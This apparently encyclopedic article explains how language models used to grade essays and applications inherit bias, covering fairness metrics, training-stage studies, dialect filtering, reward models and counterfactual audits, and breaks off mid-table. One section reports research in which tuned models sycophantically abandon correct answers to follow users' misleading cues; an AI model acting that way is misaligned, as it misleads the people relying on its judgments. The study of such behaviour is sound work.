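# Inherited bias in large language models that grade students and professionals

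## How a language model grades a person, and what counts as bias

A large language model is a program that learns statistical patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to produce new text one piece at a time. Schools, exam bodies, journals and employers use such models to score essays, short answers, manuscripts and job applications. Some of the associations these models learn in training concern people. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (Delikoura, Fung and Hui, 2025), a review of 70 studies of language models in education, notes research in which models linked certain names and dialects with particular traits and occupations. If such an association shifts an essay's score, two students of equal skill get different grades. Inherited bias is a systematic scoring error of this kind that comes from the underlying model, not from the rubric, instructions or scored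 examples that a grading product adds.

Grading with language models is new, and so is the research on it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, searched for studies that compared model scores with human ones and found three from 2023, 31 from 2024 and 31 from the first eight months of 2025. American school districts are already piloting tools such as Brisk, MagicSchool and Khanmigo for feedback on student writing, according to *Marked Pedagogies* (Tan, Phalen and Demszky, 2026).

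### One essay, from prompt to score

Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2024), at the testing company ETS, used GPT-4, a model from 2023, to grade essays from three tests: the GRE, for admission to graduate school; Praxis Core, for future teachers; and TOEFL, for people who learned English as a foreign language. Their paper, *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*, includes the prompt they used. It is a good example of a grading prompt, though the scores are now out of date.

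After a candidate types an essay, the grading program assembles one long text. The text begins with an instruction to score a student's answer using a rubric, which is the test maker's description of work at each score level. The rules for the reply follow, requiring a number and then three short reasons that can be displayed as bullet points. The text ends with the question, the rubric and the essay, each between its own pair of markers.

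The model processes this text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes how likely each possible next token is. The score is one of the tokens it generates. The model generates the score before the three reasons, so the reasons cannot have influenced the score, even though they look like an explanation of it. Subject experts judged the reasons accurate for 65% of the responses they reviewed. A prompt can also make the model write its reasoning before the score, which is called chain-of-thought prompting. Casabianca and colleagues cite work in which this made essay scores more accurate.

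This procedure uses no essays that a human has already scored, so it is a prompted grader, meaning a general model given written instructions. Other prompted graders also get two or three scored essays as examples in the prompt, but these don't change the model itself.

A fine-tuned grader starts from the same sort of model, which its makers then train further on work that humans have scored. The training software compares the model's output with the human score for each essay and adjusts the model's internal weights to shrink the difference. The resulting model predicts the scores that those particular raters would have given, so it reflects their judgment, whether good or bad. A prompted grader's scores have no such tie to human judgment unless somebody checks them against human scores afterwards.

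Older engines also predict human scores, but from things that a programmer chose to count. Project Essay Grade, from 1966, fed word count, sentence length and punctuation into a linear regression. ETS's engine e-rater uses measures of grammar, usage, mechanics, style and organisation. An auditor can open such an engine and see how many points hang on grammatical errors. Nobody can do this with the billions of weights in a language model. Feature-counting engines also return the same score for the same essay every time, whereas GPT-4 did not in ETS's consistency tests, even at the setting that minimises randomness. (A fine-tuned model from the Llama family, under the same setting, did.)

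On all three tests, e-rater's scores were closer to the human raters' scores than GPT-4's were. But e-rater had an advantage because it was trained on human ratings, while GPT-4 was given none for this task.

### Where a bias can get in

Every language model begins as a base model, which its developer trains to predict the next token in textbooks, essays, online forums, academic websites and many other kinds of text. To do this well, the model has to learn the regularities in that text. These include spelling and grammar, the difference between writing that people praise and writing that they mock, and which names, places and ways of speaking tend to appear near words like "gifted" or "struggling". Nobody writes these associations into the model or has a complete list of them.

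A base model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. In post-training, the developer trains it to follow them by using instructions paired with good answers and reinforcing outputs that people or other models rate highly. Many developers also use this stage to suppress prejudiced output, but Casabianca and colleagues warn that the effects vary between applications. Associations from the base model may survive post-training. Post-training could also add bias, because the people who rate answers have their own preferences about English.

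These two stages produce the underlying model, which is one of four places where a scoring bias can enter. The others are the human scores a company uses for tuning, the rubric and prompt, and the student data submitted with the work. Only a bias from the underlying model counts as inherited.

If human raters marked one group down, a model trained on their scores will tend to do the same. The choice of training essays also matters. Casabianca and colleagues imagine an English test whose makers tune a model on answers by native Spanish speakers, because those answers are available, and then use it to score speakers of every other language. *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring* (2025) tests the effect of training data by varying the mix of English learners and other students, then comparing the gap between the two groups in machine scores with the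 gap in human scores.

A single careless line in a rubric or prompt can introduce bias. The ETS prompt ends with an instruction to give a 0 to any answer that would frustrate a high-school English teacher. No rubric defines frustration, so the model has to rely on its training to interpret it. If the training text associates frustrated English teachers with dialect or second-language grammar, that association can affect the score. ETS did not test whether this happened, but the example shows why a prompt's bias and a model's bias can be hard to separate in practice.

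Of the ways bias can enter a grade, schools have the most direct control over the student data they give the model. Tan and colleagues took 600 eighth-grade essays and added one sentence about the student to the prompt, such as a statement of race or of a learning disability. Four models worded their feedback on identical essays differently depending on that sentence, and the differences followed stereotypes. These results concern feedback rather than scores, but the same sentence could also bias a score. Removing student data from the prompt only partly addresses the problem, since names and dialect may remain in the work itself. Student data can also distort a score without any stereotype. For example, if the prompt includes last year's grade, the model may score this year's essay closer to that grade.

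*The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (2024), a white paper by measurement specialists, gives a more detailed list of seven sources, from historical bias in the data to bias in deployment. The list of four places is enough for most buyers, because a different party is responsible for each place. For example, a school can delete a data field immediately but cannot retrain the model.

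Inherited bias deserves separate treatment because different grading products can rely on the same language model. A company can sell grading software without building a model by sending each essay to one that another company runs. Two products with different rubrics may therefore use the same model, and if it rates some variety of English too low, both start from that low rating. A student whom one teacher marks harshly may have a more lenient teacher the next year, but a shared model tends to repeat the same error, and switching suppliers may not help if the new one uses the same model. Products that share a model can still differ in bias, since a prompt may reduce or amplify it and fine-tuning, which alters the model's weights, may correct it, so an auditor has to test the whole product.

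### When a gap is a bias

*Educational Measurement Fifth Edition Chapter 14* (2026), from the field's standard handbook, lists several views of fairness from the American testing profession's joint standards. They include equal treatment during the test, access to what the test measures, valid interpretation of each person's score, and the absence of measurement bias. Measurement bias, which has an exact meaning, is the relevant concept here.

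A test is meant to measure an ability, called the construct. A score is biased when people of equal ability get different expected scores because they belong to different groups. With S for the score, θ for ability and G for group, an unbiased grader satisfies E(S | θ, G) = E(S | θ), which means that once ability is known, group membership adds nothing to the prediction of the score. The definition uses expected scores because any grader misjudges some essays. These errors amount to bias when, on average, they lower or raise one group's scores relative to those of equally able people in other groups.

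Suppose students at two schools sit the same test on fractions. One school has spent six weeks on fractions and the other has not started. The first school averages far higher. The difference in teaching may well be unjust, but the scores reflect it accurately. *Fairness in Educational Testing*, from the Center for Assessment, an American non-profit, says bluntly that anyone who required equal scores would not need the test.

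A student who is still learning English might write, after an experiment, that "the plant in the dark grow less because it not get light". In a science test the answer is right, and a grader that takes off a point for the verbs is measuring English. Since learners of English will lose such points more often than equally able classmates, the deduction is a bias. The Center for Assessment's *Evolving Expectations for Fairness in Testing* describes a similar case, in which a maths test contains so much language that it becomes a test of reading. In a test of written English, taking off a point for the verbs is proper because command of grammar is part of the construct. But if the rubric for a writing test covers only the quality of argument, a penalty for grammar is just as wrong as in science.

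### Three measures, with numbers

Nobody can observe ability directly, so auditors mostly compare machine scores with human ones. Quadratic weighted kappa is the usual summary of how well the two agree. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and it punishes large disagreements much more than small ones. RSMTool's *Evaluation Metrics*, the manual of an open-source program for checking scoring engines, defines it as follows, with M for machine scores and H for human scores:

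kappa = 2 × Cov(M, H) / [Var(M) + Var(H) + (mean of M − mean of H)²]

Five essays are enough to see how it behaves.

| | Essay 1 | Essay 2 | Essay 3 | Essay 4 | Essay 5 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | |
| Grader A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.80 |
| Grader B | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 0.20 |

Grader A scores every essay one point too low, for a total error of five points. Grader B's total error is only four points, but all of it falls on one essay, so its kappa drops sharply. An ordinary correlation would give Grader A a perfect 1 even though its scores are all too low, because it puts the essays in the right order. Essay-scoring researchers generally prefer kappa for this reason.

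In the ETS study, GPT-4's kappa with human raters was 0.76 on the GRE, 0.67 on Praxis and 0.55 on TOEFL, compared with 0.88, 0.84 and 0.60 for e-rater. Testing specialists prefer a kappa of at least 0.70. Across the studies that Li and colleagues gathered, most of them on GPT-4 or its predecessor GPT-3.5, kappa ranged from 0.00 to 0.97. In one of those studies, it ranged from 0.03 to 0.59 depending on the model, the prompt and the set of essays. A kappa measured with one model, one prompt and one kind of work is therefore a poor guide to agreement under other conditions.

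The standardized mean difference is the average machine score minus the average human score, divided by the standard deviation (spread) of the human scores. If humans average 3.5 with a standard deviation of 1.0 and the machine averages 3.3, the difference is −0.2. Auditors compute it for each group and commonly look more closely at any difference greater than 0.1 in either direction.

To measure the conditional score difference, an auditor compares the machine's scores only among people whose work received the same human score. If, among essays that humans scored 4, the machine averages 3.9 for native speakers and 3.5 for English learners, the difference is 0.4 of a point. The auditor repeats this at every score level and pools the results. Of the three measures, this one comes closest to the definition of bias, with the human score used as a proxy for ability.

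An invented batch of 1,000 essays, 900 by native speakers and 100 by English learners, shows how the three measures can differ. Human scores average 3.5 in both groups, with a spread of 1.0. The machine matches the human score on every native speaker's essay and scores every learner's essay one point lower. Because the learners are such a small group, kappa for the whole batch is still 0.95, which any exam body would consider excellent, and the overall standardized mean difference is only −0.1. For the learners alone, the standardized mean difference is −1.0 and the conditional score difference is a full point.

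Real graders show milder versions of this. *Automated Essay Scoring Incorporating Annotations from Automated Feedback Systems* (2025) reports that fine-tuned scorers agreed with human scores well above the human baseline, but the standardized mean differences for subgroups were higher than expected and were a particular concern for English learners. The ETS study of GPT-4 had too small a sample for any analysis by group, so its kappas give no evidence about bias.

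Group averages can also suggest bias where there is none. *The many dimensions of algorithmic fairness in educational applications* (Loukina, Madnani and Zechner, 2019) showed this with simulated scorers for a test of spoken English. The data covered 4,452 test-takers, in equal numbers from six native languages, with human scores from 1 to 4. One scorer used only the human score plus random noise, without using native language. It still produced a standardized mean difference of −0.13 for German speakers and +0.11 for Japanese speakers, both beyond the usual limit. This happened because noise pulls predictions toward the middle of the scale. German speakers had the highest average human score, 3.35, so their predicted scores tended to fall, while Japanese speakers averaged 2.29 and theirs tended to rise. When the analysis controlled for the human score, the effect of native language disappeared.

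GPT-4's scores on the GRE and Praxis essays also leaned toward the middle of the scale. Its median score was a point above the human one for essays that humans scored 1, 2 or 3, and a point below for essays they scored 6. A grader with this pattern will score whichever group writes weaker essays too high and the stronger group too low, even when there is no sign that identity affects the scores.

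Another simulated scorer used only each person's home country and the country where they took the test. It was grossly unfair because it ignored what people said. Yet it gave each group roughly the average that the group deserved, and native language explained just 0.2% of the variation in its raw errors. With the human score held constant, native language explained about 21%. Putting machine and human scores on a common spread before comparing group averages, as RSMTool now does, also detects this scorer's bias. These measures are still in use. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026) applied the conditional score difference and two companion measures to French essays and found no bias by gender, task or language of use in its main set. Small biases by task and language appeared only among essays on which the human raters had agreed weakly.

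### The human yardstick

That French result points to a weakness in all three measures: they rely on human scores, and raters disagree. Two human scores for the same answer correlated at 0.66 in the spoken-English data, 0.70 on TOEFL essays and 0.94 on Praxis. Noise in the human scores can make even the conditional score difference misleading when groups differ in ability. An answer that a human scored 3 is more likely to have deserved a 4 if it came from someone in a very strong group, so a machine that accurately gave it a 4 would seem to favour that group.

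Human raters can also be biased. Tan and colleagues summarise research in which teachers, especially White teachers, gave minority students too much praise and too little substantive criticism, sometimes because they feared appearing racist. They also describe research on lowered expectations for students with learning disabilities and English learners. Trained examiners are supervised more closely than classroom teachers, but their scores may still be biased. Loukina and colleagues used raters who were trained and monitored throughout, and acknowledged that the human scores might contain bias, but set that possibility aside for simplicity.

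An audit that compares a machine's scores with human scores can miss bias the machine copied from the humans. If humans mark a group down by half a point and the machine does the same, the conditional score difference is zero. A machine that marked the group correctly would show a half-point difference and look biased. Casabianca and colleagues therefore also want evidence on the fairness of the human ratings, including whether two humans agree as well on each group's work as they do overall. That check misses a prejudice that both raters share. A counterfactual test, in which the auditor has the machine score the same work twice and changes only a name or a label, does not depend on human scores.

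## Does the bias come from pretraining or from later training?

A counterfactual test can show that a grading model takes half a point off an essay because of its dialect, but not whether that bias came from pretraining or post-training. Either can produce an inherited bias, and the remedy depends on which one did. If the bias came from pretraining, some of it may remain after a supplier tunes the model on carefully marked essays, and switching to another base model might work better. If it came from post-training, the developer can change the tuning data, and a different model built on the same base may not have the bias.

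Researchers separate the effects of pretraining and later training by comparing versions of one model from different stages, or by changing one stage while holding the other fixed. Both methods require a published base version of the model, so nearly all of the evidence comes from open models, most of them far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

### Swapping the tuning data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, studied 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgment documented in people. One is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate toward itself. In the anchoring test, the model plays a manager who must decide what percentage of some equipment to allocate to a project. In a second version, the model is first asked whether the manager intends to allocate more than 74%. The bias score is the difference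 between the two answers, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. A positive score means the model makes the usual human error, and a score near zero means the extra number has no consistent effect.

The experiment used two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and the instruction dataset normally used with each. OLMo's dataset is Tulu-2, a set of conversations between users and an assistant. T5's is Flan, a collection of more than 1,000 language tasks in question-and-answer form.

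The researchers first measured how much the results vary by chance. They tuned each model on its own dataset three times, changing only the seed, a number that determines the order of the training examples and the random starting values of some weights. Scores on a general knowledge test changed little, but some biases varied widely. OLMo's bias toward the status quo was −0.53, −0.44 and +0.27 in the three runs, so a single run is poor evidence about any one bias. Averages over the three seeds were steadier, and correlated at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5 with the biases of the tuned versions that the original developers had released.

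Next came the swap, which the paper calls cross-tuning. The researchers tuned OLMo on Flan and T5 on Tulu-2, again with three seeds each. If biases come from the instruction data, the two models tuned on Flan should resemble each other. If they come from pretraining, the two versions of OLMo should. These are four of the 32 biases, averaged over seeds:

| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
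|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief bias (valid arguments) | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Anchoring | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Halo effect | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| Stereotyping | 0.00 | 0.02 | −0.01 | −0.06 |

Belief bias, which means judging an argument by how believable its conclusion is, closely follows the base model here. Anchoring does too, although the results vary more between seeds. The halo effect, in which one good trait influences the whole judgment, depends on the particular combination of model and data. Stereotyping is close to zero everywhere, so there is no meaningful bias to trace to either stage of training.

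To judge all 32 biases together, the researchers treated each tuned model's scores as a point in a 32-dimensional space and used the silhouette score to compare how tightly the points grouped by base model and by instruction data. The score is near 1 when every point sits close to its own group and far from the other, and near 0 when the groups overlap. Grouping by base model scored 0.104, grouping by instruction data 0.028, and random grouping 0.014. Only the grouping by base model beat at least 95% of random reshufflings of the labels. When the researchers used thousands of scores for individual scenarios instead of 32 averages, base model scored 0.066 and instruction data 0.034, and both beat at least 95% of reshufflings. Six models that other groups had built on Llama 2 and Mistral showed the same pattern.

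In this comparison, the biases follow pretraining more than instruction data, but the groups are loose. The average distance was 1.18 within groups that shared a base model and 1.33 between them, and much of the variation follows neither the base model nor the instruction data. OLMo and T5 also differ in size and internal design, so "pretraining" here covers every difference between the two base models, not just the text they learned from. The researchers also used a tuning method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, which could exaggerate the base model's influence. The Llama 2 and Mistral results reduce this concern because the developers of those models had tuned all the weights.

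### What tuning adds

A later study seems to reach the opposite conclusion. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to the base and tuned versions of five models. They asked each question once plainly and once with a misleading cue. The cue could be a user's remark that the answer is C, an irrelevant fact, a few worked examples with wrong answers, or a fabricated earlier reply from the model. They counted a flip when a model answered the plain question correctly but switched to the wrong answer that the cue favoured.

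| Model | Flips, base version | Flips, tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | about 5,950 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62 | about 5,220 |
| Mistral 7B | 95 | about 5,630 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 280 | about 7,150 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5,580 | about 3,680 |

Raw counts may exaggerate the contrast, since a model that gets fewer plain questions right has fewer correct answers that can flip. For OLMo 2, the paper also reports flips as a share of the questions the model had answered correctly. That share rose from 5.3% in the base version to 57.7% after supervised tuning, the stage of post-training in which a model learns from example answers. The increase is still more than tenfold, and it came before any training on human preferences.

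Qwen is an exception. Its developers used earlier tuned Qwen models to filter some of its pretraining text and to write some of it. Gupta and colleagues mention this as a possible reason but could not test it. If they are right, a base model can pick up the habits of tuned models from text those models wrote, so pretraining and post-training are less separate than their names suggest.

A base model might encode a cue without its output changing, so Gupta and colleagues also looked inside the models with a method called probing. As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for prompts on which a tuned model flipped, did the same for prompts on which it did not flip, and subtracted the second average from the first to get a direction. The further a new prompt's activations lie along this direction,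 the more they resemble the activations from prompts on which the model flipped.

They tested each direction on questions from a dataset not used to calculate it. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen flip lies further along the direction than a randomly chosen non-flip, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The tuned models averaged between 0.69 and 0.82. Subtracting the direction from a model's activations restored the right answer in 7% to 20% of flips, compared with less than 5% for a random direction, so the direction has some causal role in the error.

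Most base models flip too rarely for anyone to calculate a direction from their own mistakes. The researchers therefore gave each base model the same prompts as its tuned version and tested whether the base model's activations separated the prompts on which the tuned version would flip from those on which it would not. Since the flipped questions might simply be harder, they repeated the test without the cues and subtracted the result. This left a signal of only 0.01 to 0.09 in the four families other than Qwen. The corresponding figure for tuned models was 0.20 to 0.31 above chance, from which the paper concludes that tuning amplifies the signal three- to fivefold.

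That multiple is rough because the figure for base models is adjusted for question difficulty, while the figure for tuned models is only a margin over chance. "Amplifies" may also be the wrong word, because the directions in the base models barely lined up with those in the tuned ones. Their average similarity was 0.04 to 0.10, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Much of what the tuned models use to follow a cue therefore seems to be new. The clearest trace in the base models came from the user's suggested answer, with a signal of 0.17, compared with an average of 0.03 for five other cues.

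### Whether the two results conflict

The two findings mostly don't conflict, because the studies measured different things. Gupta and colleagues measured how strongly a model shows a bias before and after tuning. Itzhak and colleagues grouped tuned models by how similar their biases were. A bias can be almost invisible in a base model, grow large in tuning, and still take a form that depends on the base model. Itzhak and colleagues also recorded this kind of growth. On invalid arguments, OLMo's belief bias was 0.00 in the base version and 0.53 in the released tuned version, and T5's went from 0.03 to 0.39.

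The biases also differ in kind. Deferring to a user's hint is close to following an instruction, which post-training is meant to teach, so it is not very surprising that base models don't do it. However, most of the other cues are not instructions, and tuned models followed those too. A model can link a dialect to low ability without any instruction-following. The same grader could defer to a teacher's remark in the prompt that a student is weak and also be biased by the student's dialect when there is no such remark.

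Neither study asked a model to grade student work, and neither compared scores by social group. Gupta and colleagues left out the one test in their benchmark that has the model judge answers. The two studies make it plausible that a grader's bias depends on both stages of training, but they can't show how much each stage contributes.

### Stereotypes at each stage of training

Studies of social stereotypes are closer to a school's concerns. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. It used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent" in place of "lazy". The bias score is the share of pairs in which the model finds the stereotyped sentence more probable, so 50% means no overall preference.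 In the smallest OLMo 2 model, the preference for stereotypes rose most sharply in the first 7% of pretraining. It then stayed fairly level through post-training, with small shifts for some kinds of stereotype.

The same researchers measured how often the paired words occur near each other in samples of the pretraining text. The model tended to show a stronger stereotyped preference for pairs with a stronger stereotyped association in the text. This correlation was absent at the start of training and consistently significant from step 2,000 onward. It is the most direct evidence here that a model learns associations about people from its pretraining text, although a correlation doesn't prove that the word pairings cause the preference. *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) adds more limited evidence that the bias is stable. It found that the neurons most involved in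 social bias in Olmo 3 sit in nearly the same layers throughout post-training.

Tests that ask a model questions give different results from tests that measure the probability it assigns to sentences. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared the base and tuned versions of Llama 3 70B, a 2024 model. When they asked directly whether "black" is related to things like a revolver, agreement fell from 49.6% in the base version to 8.13% in the tuned one. When they asked the model to pair "black" and "white" with a wallet and a revolver, or with similar good and bad words, the share of answers that paired "black" with the bad word rose from 64.1% to 91.4%, compared with the 50% expected of an unbiased model.

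Sun and colleagues think the tuned model reads the two words as colours, so it doesn't apply whatever it learned about avoiding racial bias. The result may reflect how the model treats colour words more than how it treats people, since the figure fell to 38.5% with names such as DeShawn and Jake. Still, post-training plainly changed how the model expressed an existing association, making the stated form look better while the unstated form got worse. Hofmann and colleagues found a similar split between stated race and dialect.

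Post-training data can also produce a preference that the base model lacks. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) tracked a bias toward harmless options through the training stages of OLMo 3 and 3.1. In the chat version, the bias rose sharply when the developers trained the model on ranked pairs of chat replies. In the reasoning version, the same stage used pairs that differed in the quality of their reasoning, and the bias never appeared. The content of the preference data seems to explain the difference.

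### From web text to a score

None of these studies traces a bias from training text to a grade. Other researchers have documented separate steps by which this could happen, most of them for African American English. Many Black Americans speak this rule-governed variety of English, in which "he be driving" means that he drives habitually.

Text in African American English is scarce in pretraining data. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, ran a dialect classifier over 12 open collections. It labeled 0.007% of documents in RedPajama as African American English, 0.18% in RedPajama's less filtered successor, and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational pages. The exact figures are unreliable, because when native speakers checked a sample of the flagged documents from the C4 collection, they found features of the dialect in fewer than half. Many of the rest were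 lists of search terms or musicians' names. Of the texts in filtered C4 that did have such features, the checkers thought 51% were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Some of these came from companies imitating the dialect on social media.

Developers use automatic filters to discard web pages that look toxic, badly written or not English. Of the 16 filters that Deas and colleagues tested, 13 were more likely to discard African American English than the English associated with white Americans. The makers of the C4 dataset dropped every page that contained a word from a list of banned terms. By Deas and colleagues' counts, this removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of those classified as African American English.

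The scarcity and the filtering are well established, at least for open collections, but their effect on grades is conjecture. Deas and colleagues examined the text as a potential source of bias but did not measure how any model treats dialect. Yahia and colleagues compared models trained on differently filtered text, but they measured stereotypes rather than the treatment of dialect, and the effect of filtering had no consistent direction. Keeping only the documents that one quality filter ranked in the top 10% raised one of their bias scores by 3.70 percentage points for one collection and lowered it by 1.85 for another.

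A related idea is that models learn to treat formal prose as good prose. The best-known evidence for this is dated, because it concerns GPT-3, a model from 2020. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt the filter used to select GPT-3's training data. The filter was trained to distinguish books, Wikipedia and popular web articles, which were treated as high quality, from random web pages. They ran it on 910,000 articles from American high-school newspapers. Newspapers from larger schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher. Each effect was modest, and together the school and area characteristics explained only 14% of the variation between schools. Opinion pieces that used "I" or "you" scored about five points lower on a 100-point scale, other things being equal.

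The researchers also ran the filter on 12,100 TOEFL essays that examiners had already scored. Its scores correlated only weakly with the examiners' scores (0.12). The essay question affected the filter's scores far more than the quality of the answer did, and essays about advertising scored highest.

This shows a preference in a filter but doesn't establish one in a grader. A filter discards text without labeling it, so a model trained on the rest learns that formal prose is common, which is different from learning that it deserves a high mark. For the scarcity of dialect text to lower a grade, the model would have to treat unusual wording as poor wording, or have learned negative associations from the dialect text that remained, some of which exaggerates how people speak. These papers don't test either possibility.

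The last step concerns reward models, which give numerical scores to text. Developers train them on pairs of answers in which people or other models have marked the better one, then use their scores in post-training to reinforce highly rated answers. Because a reward model is itself a kind of grader, its treatment of dialect bears on grading more directly than a filter's does. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models. When software translated the answers into African American English, the models picked the better of two answers an average of four percentage points less often, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17. All 17 also scored the standard English version of an answer higher than its translation, by moderate to large margins.

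But the translation software may account for part of this, since speakers of African American English had rated the naturalness of one of its two components at only about 3 out of 5. On pairs written by people, the preference for standard English largely disappeared. Six models significantly favoured standard English, nine significantly favoured African American English, and two showed no clear difference. These pairs were mostly tweets, scored without a question before them, so they are also an imperfect test. The preference is therefore well supported for machine-translated answers but open to doubt for real writing. Mire and colleagues did not examine whether it carries over into the grades that a tuned model gives.

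Writers sometimes combine these findings into one causal explanation. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) describe models' trouble with dialect as a direct result of gaps in pretraining data, which reward models then reinforce. Their own experiment measured how often models refuse requests and how they word their replies, and did not test this explanation. The explanation may well be true, but it draws on separate studies of separate models, and there is no evidence for the links between them.

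### A test that would separate the sources

A fine-tuned grader may also inherit bias from the human scores used to tune it. Separating the influence of those scores from that of the base model requires applying the design that Itzhak and colleagues used to grading, by tuning different base models on the same scored essays and tuning the same base model on different scored essays.

The closest evidence so far concerns values. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from Llama and Gemma on the same preference data with the same settings. They then had each model score one-word answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. The Llama-based models gave relatively higher scores to words about achievement and independence, such as "freedom", while the Gemma-based models favored words about relationships,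 such as "love". The gap narrowed early in training and then stopped narrowing.

More preference data narrowed the gap between models built on Llama and Gemma, but it took about 100,000 pairs to bring them close together. Models built on Qwen still showed a gap with that much data. The researchers started from tuned versions of each model, but they found the same split in versions that had only been pretrained. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports a similar carry-over, in which reward models slightly favour text written by their own base model regardless of the preference data used to train them.

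The figure of 100,000 is for preference pairs, so it doesn't apply directly to scored essays. It still suggests that a grader tuned on the few thousand marked answers to a new exam question could keep much of its base model's leanings.

In a grading version of the test, researchers would take two base models and two sets of essays scored by different groups of examiners, and train all four combinations with several seeds each. They would then give every grader the same essays in standard English and in dialect, and record how many points the dialect version loses. Suppose the losses came out like this (the numbers are invented):

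| | Tuned on scores from examiners 1 | Tuned on scores from examiners 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model A | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Base model B | 0.20 | 0.05 |

Changing the base model from A to B cuts the loss by 0.20 of a point, whichever examiners supplied the scores, and changing the examiners cuts it by 0.15 with either base model. Pretraining and later training therefore both contribute, and the supplier knows roughly how much each change helps. With only one seed per combination, the table would be weak evidence, because some of Itzhak and colleagues' scores varied widely between seeds.

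The grid detects only differences between graders, and two base models that learned from much the same web text may share a bias. All four graders would then mark dialect down by the same amount, and nobody could tell whether the models or the examiners were responsible. A third set of training scores solves this by giving each essay the same score with and without dialect. If a grader tuned on this set still marks the dialect version down, the penalty comes from the underlying model. Researchers could also add a deliberate deduction of known size to a fourth set, to test how readily each model picks up a bias from its training scores.

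One study already gives a hint of what the matched set might show. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and Pooja C. (2026) tuned models to treat matching tweets in the two varieties alike. The tuning weakened the link between dialect and some stereotyped traits when a model judged one tweet at a time, but not reliably when it judged both together.

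Researchers could also measure how much of the inherited bias comes from pretraining and how much from post-training by running the whole experiment twice, starting once from each model's pretrained version and once from the version its developer tuned. This is possible only with models whose developers release both versions.

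## Same work, different name or label

Schools and exam bodies can rarely retrain a model, but anyone with access to a grader can run a counterfactual test, which scores the same work twice and changes only one cue about the writer. If a difference in scores persists over many repetitions, it must come from that cue.

### From résumés to essays

The method comes from research on hiring. In a correspondence audit, researchers send employers fictitious job applications and use the applicant's name to signal race or gender. A well-known example is the 2004 study by the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* An employer would probably notice the same résumé arriving under two names, but a language model normally keeps no memory between requests, so an auditor can send it the same essay under both names hundreds of times.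 *Audit-style framework for evaluating bias in large language models* (2025) applies the method to education by having a model choose one of two students for an award.

For an essay x and two cues a and b, the effect of the cue is

effect = average of [S(x, a) − S(x, b)]

where S is the score and the average covers many essays and repeated runs. Two copies of an essay show the same ability, so any effect other than zero is a bias under the definition given earlier, as long as the cue is irrelevant to the construct. Without human scores, though, the test can't show which of the two scores is wrong. If an essay gets 70 under one name and 73 under another, the grader may be too harsh on the first writer or too lenient on the second.

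Many graders give varying scores to the same text, so the auditor needs to know how much scores differ when the text and the cue stay the same. A cue can also suggest several things at once. A name may suggest social class as well as race, so a difference in scores between two names has more than one possible cause.

### Effects on scores

The first studies in education used models that are now out of date. In 2023, Melissa Warr, Nicole Oster and Roger Isaac gave ChatGPT 3.5 identical student writing but varied the description of the student's race, social class or school. *BAIS* (Mishra, 2023) reports that mentioning race raised scores above a control prompt's, but that scores for "Black" and "White" students did not differ significantly. The gaps between low-income or public-school students and affluent students at elite private schools were substantial. In *Racist or just biased?*, Warr,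 Mishra and Oster (2024) add that the phrase "inner-city school" lowered scores while the word "Black" raised them. They suspect that OpenAI had guarded ChatGPT against bias when a prompt states race, but they cannot prove it.

Such a split would fit the finding of Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, that models can pass direct tests for prejudice and still make prejudiced associations. But low income and an inner-city school are also signs of social class, so a model that marked down poorer students and ignored race could have produced the same scores. That would be unfair too, but these cues can't separate class bias from racial bias.

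Mishra, Warr and Oster (2024), in *Gen AI is Racist. Period*, put the cue inside the essay. They gave five models a short passage by an imaginary seventh-grader about getting ready for homework. The student plays rap music in one version and classical in the other. Each model scored each version 50 times on a 100-point scale. After readers objected, the team repeated the experiment with country music in place of classical.

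| Model | Classical | Rap | Country | Rap, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo | 84.72 | 82.52 | 82.80 | 83.10 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 78.96 | 77.22 | 78.29 | 77.74 |
| GPT-4o | 84.70 | 83.50 | 83.90 | 85.06 |
| Claude Opus | 80.96 | 80.84 | 80.79 | 80.47 |
| Gemini | 81.43 | 81.02 | 79.76 | 81.42 |

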